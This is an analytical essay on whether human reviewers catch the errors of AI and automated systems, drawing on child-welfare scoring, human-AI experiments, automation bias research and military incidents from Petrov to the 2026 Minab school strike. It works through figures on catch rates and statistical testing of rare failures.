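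Suppose that 30 launchers and 70 replicas are in the field and look identical in every image. An observer who sees only images and strikes whatever looks like a launcher will be right 30% of the time. Now suppose that a separate source reports which vehicles have moved in the past day, and that 80% of the launchers have moved but only 10% of the replicas have. An officer who strikes only vehicles that have moved will hit 24 launchers and seven replicas, so he will be right 77% of the time but miss six launchers.

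The improvement comes from the independent evidence, and a machine with access to the same reports could apply the same rule as the officer. A person is more useful when the evidence is something nobody planned for, such as a phone call from a villager who saw soldiers unloading a wooden launcher. The enemy can also respond by towing the replicas around, so that movement no longer distinguishes them from real launchers.

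Human approval protects only against tricks that make a machine propose a strike. Camouflage prevents the machine from reporting anything, so an officer who reviews only its proposals will never see the hidden soldier. Someone has to watch at least part of the original video to catch the marine in the box. An army with hundreds of drones in the air could have people check a random sample of the footage in which the machine found nothing. If they watched 5% of that footage and noticed every walking box in it, they would still miss 95% of the boxes, but even a few discoveries would alert the army to the trick.

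## Do people catch the machine's rare and serious errors?

The reviewers in the earlier examples stopped 80% or 20% of wrong strikes, but those figures were invented. Measuring real reviewers requires three separate quantities. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that reviewers stop, and the spoil rate is the share of its right outputs that they overrule. The third is the difference in catch rate between severe and mild errors.

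If the machine errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer has catch rate *c* and spoil rate *f*, the reviewer changes average accuracy by

*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

This assumes that overruling a wrong output makes the decision right. As with the veto described earlier, accuracy can fall even when the reviewer is useful. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs lowers accuracy by almost one percentage point.

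### How low a catch rate can be

Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is a severe error and the rest are right. If a severe error does *R* times as much harm as wrongly blocking a right proposal, the reviewer reduces expected harm when 0.001*cR* > 0.999*f*, or

*c* > 999*f* / *R*

| Harm of a severe error, compared with blocking a right proposal | Catch rate needed if the reviewer blocks 1% of right proposals | Catch rate needed if he blocks 5% |
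|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 20% | 99.9% |
| 200 times | 5% | 25% |
| 500 times | 2% | 10% |

If a severe error is 200 times as bad, a reviewer who rarely interferes can miss 19 out of 20 severe errors and still break even, although accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 98.9%. But the reviewer has to do better than chance, because someone who blocks 5% of proposals at random catches 5% of the severe errors, which is too few in every row.

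This argument would no longer hold if a severe error were more than 999 times as bad, because the machine's errors would then do more harm than its right proposals do good, and the army should block everything. So a very low required catch rate can be a reason to reject the machine rather than add a reviewer. The table leaves out the reviewer's pay and the delay he causes.

### A hotline with faulty scores

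The most favourable evidence comes from a real fault in a program used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's hotline for child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that estimates the risk that the authorities will remove each child from home and the risk that someone will report the child again. Staff saw a single score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the case. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the program flagged the case, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

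De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when some of these scores were wrong because the program's queries to live databases of family records sometimes returned zero instead of the true value. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones. The program showed staff only the score, so they couldn't see the false zeros. But they had the details of the call and could look up the correct information in the records themselves.

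Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the under-scored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated. Among cases that should have had a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They therefore missed large errors in the score no more often than small ones.

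Staff didn't need to know that a score was wrong to do this. In a re-analysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) point out that the fault did not affect cases at random. The under-scored cases seem to have been riskier than even their correct scores indicated, so staff may have noticed danger signs in the call or the records. That still protects the child, but staff need information that the fault hasn't corrupted.

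The results are less reassuring for wrong flags. Staff investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Fogliato and colleagues count only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance. They also found tentative evidence that wrong flags led staff to open investigations that were less likely to end in services.

This difference matters for weapons because a score that is too low resembles a machine overlooking a target, while a wrong flag resembles a machine proposing a strike on the wrong one. The hotline study provides good evidence that people can make up for the first kind of error, but little evidence about the second. It also gives no spoil rate, because staff left about a third of flagged cases uninvestigated and the study has no outcomes to show how many of those decisions were mistakes.

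Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A fault that turns a high score into a middling one may therefore do little harm, because staff fall back on their own judgement, but a falsely extreme score is more likely to influence them.

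### What experiments on average performance can show

Controlled experiments are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, which is the case that matters for the machines discussed here, the combination did much worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).

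The pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

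Neither analysis separates the catch rate from the spoil rate. In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people working alone reached 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers reached 69%. The people who saw its answers might have corrected 20% of the AI's errors and spoiled 13% of its right answers, or corrected 50% of its errors and spoiled 24% of its right answers. Both would give 69% accuracy, but the second would be far more useful if the AI's errors were severe. In the same researchers' test with photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

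Vaccaro and colleagues write that it may be worth including people who reduce rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average. They found that people usually lower the accuracy of a better machine, but most of the experiments counted every error equally, so the results can't show whether people also prevent the machine's worst errors.

### When people see the machine's answer first

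*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how many errors people could catch. The researchers gave questions on subjects such as science, long texts and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 online participants. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9% of the time. Software then chose between the two answers according to how confident each side was. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

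People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, or about 29% of the model's errors. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%. The software captured almost none of this gain because the model's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence did not predict whether it was right. People could still have helped there, since in one set they were better at noticing manipulation, while the model was better at detecting technical threats. As with KataGo, asking for human help only when the machine's confidence is low could miss errors that people would catch.

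Showing people the model's answers did not clearly help them catch its errors. On the questions where the model was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. They gained mostly by adopting correct answers. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that committees did worse on Claude Sonnet's errors after seeing its suggestions. The participants in both studies were members of the public, and experts might resist wrong answers better.

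Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to a machine. It causes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows the machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Experts are susceptible too. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the example of police in London, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. People may defer more when tasks are complex or time is short, and they seem to defer less when they have to answer for the result.

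People can also trust a machine too little. American judges often override risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and Green cites evidence that these overrides usually make decisions worse. Many doctors in the NOHARM study also made little use of good advice from GPT-5.4. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may improve the catch rate, which automation bias lowers, but the added distrust may also raise the spoil rate.

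### Rare errors are easier to miss

A machine's errors can also be harder to catch when they are rare, because people tend to miss things that seldom appear. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

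When a person reviews a machine's work, the targets to find are the machine's errors. If Wolfe's figures applied, a reviewer would catch 93% of errors in a test where half the outputs were wrong, but only 70% in service with a machine that erred 1% of the time. An army that filled its tests with errors to save time would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch in service.

The effect doesn't make a more accurate machine more dangerous overall. Out of 1,000 outputs, a reviewer would miss 35 errors if the machine erred half the time, and three if it erred 1% of the time. A catch rate of 70% is still far above most of the rates in the earlier table. But Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for, whereas a reviewer may face an error nobody has described to him.

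The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven changes that Wolfe's team tried, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right. It also caused more false alarms, so people may have become readier to report a target without becoming better at seeing one. A person reviewing a weapon's strikes would then block more correct strikes as well as more wrong ones.

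Inattention partly explains why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that misses of clearly visible targets are almost entirely random. If so, a second look at the same image should often find what the first missed. If each look independently missed 30% of targets, the two together would miss 9%, though the second look takes more time.

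Reviewers might pay more attention to a rare error if it were severe. The closest evidence here comes from experiments with rewards. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried different rewards than when all carried the same reward. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. This suggests that emphasising the worst errors can help reviewers catch more of them, but not enough to fully offset their rarity. The effect could be larger when the stakes are real, because a small laboratory reward is a weak substitute for the risk of killing civilians.

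In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how often an AI tool erred. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error and $0.21 after five. At the success rates participants had seen, the chance was worth about $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, so bids fell by less than a third of the drop in value. Some caution was reasonable after only ten examples, especially as participants had to write their own instructions for the tool.

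Participants bid slightly less when the tool had failed on easy diagrams ($0.23) than when it had failed on hard ones ($0.25), but the difference wasn't significant. So failures that would look strange in a person didn't clearly make people warier. The experiment measured people's willingness to rely on the tool, not whether they could spot its errors or whether they reacted more strongly to severe ones.

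### When oversight gives false security

Governments often require human review without evidence that reviewers can do the job. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, and he argues that an agency can satisfy these by having an official approve whatever the machine proposes. Another 14 emphasise human discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defines "meaningful" precisely.

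Green's larger objection is that such rules can make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, accepted that a risk score called COMPAS was imperfect but allowed courts to consider it in sentencing because judges could use their discretion. If judges can't tell good scores from bad ones, their discretion offers little protection, yet it helped justify the system's use. When something goes wrong, the blame may also fall on the official who approved the decision instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

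Suppose that an agency will accept at most one severe error in 10,000 decisions, and its machine makes four. The agency assumes that reviewers will catch 80% of them, so it expects 0.8 to get through and puts the machine into service. If the reviewers catch only 30%, then 2.8 get through, which is more than the agency accepts. Catching 30% would still help if the machine would be in service anyway, but this agency would have rejected the machine without reviewers, and it accepted the machine only because it overestimated how many errors they would catch. Whether the public is worse off also depends on how many severe errors people would have made without the machine.

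The main reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline's staff did well partly because they had access to the original records and time to inspect them. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Staff who have always worked with the score may lack that skill, so early success could fade as experienced people leave. The researchers also suggest that showing staff the program's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or persuaded staff that they no longer needed to check the records.

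Dividing the work may also help. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though studies with this design may have differed in other ways. For example, a person could check whether a building has become a clinic while the machine identifies the vehicles outside it.

Green acknowledges that the hotline's staff corrected many errors, but he considers most of the evidence unfavourable. He would still let an agency use an algorithm with human oversight if it first showed that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned form of oversight works, and then obtained public approval. By that standard, the hotline study would support relying on staff to notice children whose scores are too low, but not to resist wrong flags. An army would need separate evidence that its officers stop wrong strikes, from tests with the same time limits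 and information as in real use, and with errors as rare as those it expects there.

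## What the military record shows

No army has published a test of how often its officers stop wrong strikes, so both sides of the argument rely on a few incidents. In one, a person rejected a machine's false warning. In others, people misread a machine's correct output, or approved a strike because their judgment and the machine's output were based on the same false information.

### Petrov and the five missiles

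On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

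Petrov explained his reasoning to the Washington Post in 1999. He expected a real American attack to begin with a mass of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was never certain, and later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even.

His first argument was stronger than he may have realised. Suppose that a real attack begins on one night in 100,000, and that the system always detects it but also raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. About 1% of warnings would then be real. If half of all false alarms show so few missiles but only 1% of real attacks do, the chance that this warning is real falls to about 0.02%.

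A program could do the same calculation if its designers had thought of it, but Petrov could use a fact about American strategy that nobody had built into the system. Scharre writes more generally that autonomous systems can't step outside their instructions and use common sense, as people can.

Human involvement reduced the danger that night, but nobody knows by how much. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors and the political leadership would still have had to order a launch, and they might have waited for radar confirmation. The outcome may also have depended on who was on duty. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders.

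### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined recorded data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which uses radar and computers to track aircraft. The airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards them and that its signal belonged to an F-14 fighter.

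The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the captain fired, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The inquiry concluded that the crew misread their instruments because they were under stress and expected an attack. An operator hadn't moved the area his receiver covered as the airliner flew on, so the military signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

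The machine's data were right, but its design made them easy to misread. The display gave altitude as a number, so a crew member had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. According to some later analyses, the system had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude falling.

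People made the harm worse here by replacing correct data with a false report. But Aegis might still have fired on its own. It measured altitude correctly but couldn't recognise an airliner, and the crew had classified the aircraft as an assumed enemy because it came from an airfield that fighters also used. An automated system would have spared the aircraft if it were programmed to fire only at descending aircraft, but not if it were programmed to fire at every assumed enemy within a certain distance.

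The captain of a nearby American frigate, the Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. An ensemble needs members who don't all make the same mistake, and these two captains didn't. But no rule required the Vincennes to get a second ship's agreement before firing, and a captain who believes he is under attack may not have time to ask for it.

### The Patriot batteries

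The Patriot system made the first mistake in both fatal shootdowns of 2003. It classified the American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Both times, soldiers accepted the classification and fired.

The Tornado's crew died partly because the people at the battery had little other information. Brookings reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones also failed. In the F/A-18 case, the operator did have information he could have checked. A later study by the Center for Naval Analyses found that he approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny", a clear case of automation bias.

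The crews had reason to trust the system. They expected heavy missile attacks, in which a slow response could be fatal, and had to assume that the automatic functions worked. Instead, few missiles came and there were many friendly aircraft in the sky, which the system's users hadn't planned for.

Human approval didn't prevent these deaths, but the two cases aren't enough to judge how useful it was overall, because published accounts don't give the number of wrong recommendations that crews rejected. If crews rejected 18 and accepted only these two, they caught 90% of the system's dangerous errors, but the share could also be as low as zero.

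The Army later changed its rules so that crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the machine detects and tracks the target but a person decides whether and when to fire. Crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did. The system had misclassified the two aircraft of 2003 as these types of missile, so the same error could still lead it to engage a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

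### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts it at at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, 120 of them children, based on Iranian data that could not be independently verified.

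The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, and the United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials who described the inquiry to journalists. Many news reports repeat the same interviews, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

According to these officials, the error began with a record that had once been correct. The school stood on land that used to belong to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the American target database still listed the site as military. The signs of change went back years:

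- Between 2013 and 2016, a wall appeared between the school and the base, according to Amnesty's analysis of satellite images.
- By 2018, an image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games, as NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes.
- In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a tool with no link to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated its entry.

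The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used satellite images that were seven years old and didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because seven-year-old images would date from about 2019. The staff may have used older or less detailed images than the report suggests.

The school's entry was probably not the only outdated one. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on data entered by hand, and its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. A poor method of updating entries can put many buildings across a country at risk.

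Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target before the strike. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. An optional step called target vetting checks the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on it looked at the site.

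Planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Ten people working 12 hours a day for three days could have spent about 22 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and one person could have spent about two.

They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports and helps staff choose and rank targets. It cut hours of work to minutes. Some staff expected it to notice outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Nothing published so far shows that Maven decided to strike the school, and officials say people kept control of the final decision.

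*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If the school had been the only wrong target, the campaign's targeting would have been more than 99.99% accurate. The true accuracy is unknown, and UN investigators have criticised at least one other strike from the same day.

### Two readings of Minab

One view is that people failed and better AI might have saved the school. Albergotti (2026) reported this view in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former officials and people familiar with the campaign. In his account, the site had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades, and analysts had missed both changes visible from space and public information, including Iranian business listings that named the school. A program that searched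 such listings, or compared new images with old ones, could have flagged the building for a closer look.

Some evidence supports this. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. But the software's developers knew by then what kind of error to look for, and the number of anomalies and false alarms isn't public. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes a test by the company Vals in which the model Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of trials when given satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025.

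The other reading is that the software and everyone who used it relied on one false input, and that speed left little chance to discover the error. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing that a target is a school. Only about 3% of such errors would get past all five. If the reviewers all work from the same outdated entry and each has only a 5% chance of questioning it, 77% would get through. On this reading, more approvals of the same kind would have helped very little. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

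The evidence fits parts of both readings. The rush and the cut in staff removed some of the last opportunities to check the building's false entry, and trust in Maven may have made a check seem unnecessary. But AI did not create the false entry, and haste can't be the whole explanation, because staff had reviewed the building before without correcting the entry.

Both readings can also leave out the human analyst who caught the error in 2019, when he or she noticed the changes about seven years before the strike. The people who chose the targets never learned of it. Catching errors doesn't help if the corrections don't reach the people making the decision. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

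Human approval in the final days seems to have neither reduced nor caused the harm. An autonomous weapon that took its targets from the same database would presumably have hit the same building. Officials had increased the risk earlier by setting the pace of the campaign and reducing the team responsible for looking for civilians.

### How accurate is Maven?

In the best-known figures for Maven, the machine made more mistakes than human analysts, which is evidence against the first view's assumption that it makes fewer. In February 2024, the journalist Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

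These figures are from 2024 and concern one unit's experience with recognising objects in images, though they are often quoted as if they described Maven today. Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, gives lower figures for the first generation of models. Their detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). This suggests the models had improved by 2024, although the tests may have differed. No official figure for the version used in Iran seems to be public.

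It also isn't clear what the 60% measures. If it is the share of real tanks that Maven finds, it doesn't measure how often Maven labels civilian vehicles as tanks. As with the rare disease described earlier, most alerts could be false where real tanks are scarce, even if Maven mislabelled only a small share of civilian vehicles.

The military adopted a less accurate system largely because it was fast. A targeting officer told Manson that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That reduces the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. A person who is supposed to correct the machine's mistakes has to spend some of the time saved looking for them.

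A machine can also increase harm when it recognises an object correctly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said that all three were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never published the results of a second review.

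Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so the detection would count as a success in a recognition test. People decided it was a threat. If Barakat's account is true, the men would probably have got home safely had Maven also missed them.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article also contains the only published attempt here to compare civilian harm before and after the military introduced AI. He wrote it with Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, which published the same analysis as *Maven's dawn* on 18 November 2026. According to Manson, Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. The analysis compares the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's summary gives these counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

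| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

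The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The rounded shares correspond to about nine harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time.

The military also changed its rules in 2017. Before then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The first Trump administration loosened this standard by designating part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the changes let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. Either change could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without any AI. Shabibi names the rules and the wider use of private contractors as possible causes besides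 AI.

The new designation came in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. Splitting the data at both dates would give a better test, although the numbers in each period would be small. If harm per strike rose in spring 2017 and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose only after December, Maven would become a more likely cause.

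Later events also suggest that policy drives the number of strikes. The military still had Maven under President Biden, yet it struck Somalia far less often than under Trump. In the first year of Trump's second term, the number of strikes there rose to 144.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars includes alleged strikes that the United States hasn't acknowledged. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that such broad criteria help expose covert attacks but risk blaming the United States for strikes by others. Official figures, however, may miss most deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from the better-documented cases, while American forces have confirmed five. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison total at least 104 deaths, more than the low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign,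 so his comparison probably includes weaker reports too.

The best comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes in the same months that didn't, but the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used it. In February 2024, however, Schuyler Moore said that Maven had helped to identify targets in Iraq. Airwars notes local reports of up to three civilian deaths in those strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, but one such case can't establish an error rate.

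Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that modest claim. His headline may lead readers to think that Maven increased harm, which the figures don't show. The figures also illustrate why accuracy per strike is not enough to judge a targeting tool, because a tool that finds more targets can lead to more deaths even if each strike is as careful as before.

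### Which incidents people remember

The Petrov incident is the only one of these in which a person clearly stopped a machine's error. Such cases may not be rare, though. An officer who rejects a false alert seldom makes the news, because nothing happens, and even Petrov's story stayed secret for years.

Disasters that machines prevent are probably even less visible. If a program removes a clinic from a target list, no one fires on it, and there may be no record that anyone would have. A person who refuses an order or overrules a computer can tell the story later. Suppose people prevent 20 disasters that machines would have caused, and machines prevent 20 that people would have caused. If half of the first 20 become known but only one of the second 20, the public hears of ten disasters prevented by people and one prevented by a machine.

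The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that takes control and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has lost consciousness. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. These rescues are easy to count, and easier to reconstruct than targeting decisions, because the aircraft records when the computer took over and the path it was on leaves little doubt about what would have happened otherwise.

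Machines may also get too much attention when they fail. Albergotti notes that critics blamed AI for Minab almost immediately, and that a single fatal accident led Uber to shut down its self-driving programme. Soldiers' scattered mistakes rarely receive such scrutiny, though they account for much of the human toll. A list of famous incidents can therefore make machines look worse than they are, because their failures are widely reported while their successes leave little record.

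Survivorship bias also distorts the record of nuclear false alarms. In 1979, a training program made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. People rejected these too. But if anyone had believed such a warning and started a nuclear war, there might be no one left to study the mistake. A perfect record among the cases we can study is therefore weaker evidence of human reliability than it seems.

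Public accounts of near misses may omit what prevented the mistake. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, but it doesn't explain what stopped them. The case resembles Petrov's if an officer doubted the analysis, but it supports the argument for better machines if a second database contradicted the first.

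Armies could learn more from routine records than from famous incidents. For each proposed strike, they could record what the machine recommended, what each reviewer decided before and after seeing that recommendation, and what investigators later found at the site. They would also have to investigate a sample of blocked strikes to find wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

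## Can rare catastrophic errors be measured in advance?

An army could soon learn from routine records how often its machine errs, but learning how often it fails catastrophically would take far longer. If a machine errs in 2% of decisions, a test of 10,000 independent decisions will contain about 200 errors, and chance will rarely move that count by more than 28. The testers can therefore put the error rate between about 1.7% and 2.3%. But a machine that fails catastrophically once in a million decisions would have a 99% chance of completing the same test without such a failure. For a machine that fails ten times as often, the chance would be 90%, so the test hardly distinguishes the two.

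### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for what a clean record proves. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

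After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. The 95% means that a machine with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* trials, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*.

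*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

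The same fleet could settle the question for injuries much sooner. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about nine weeks of driving, would be enough.

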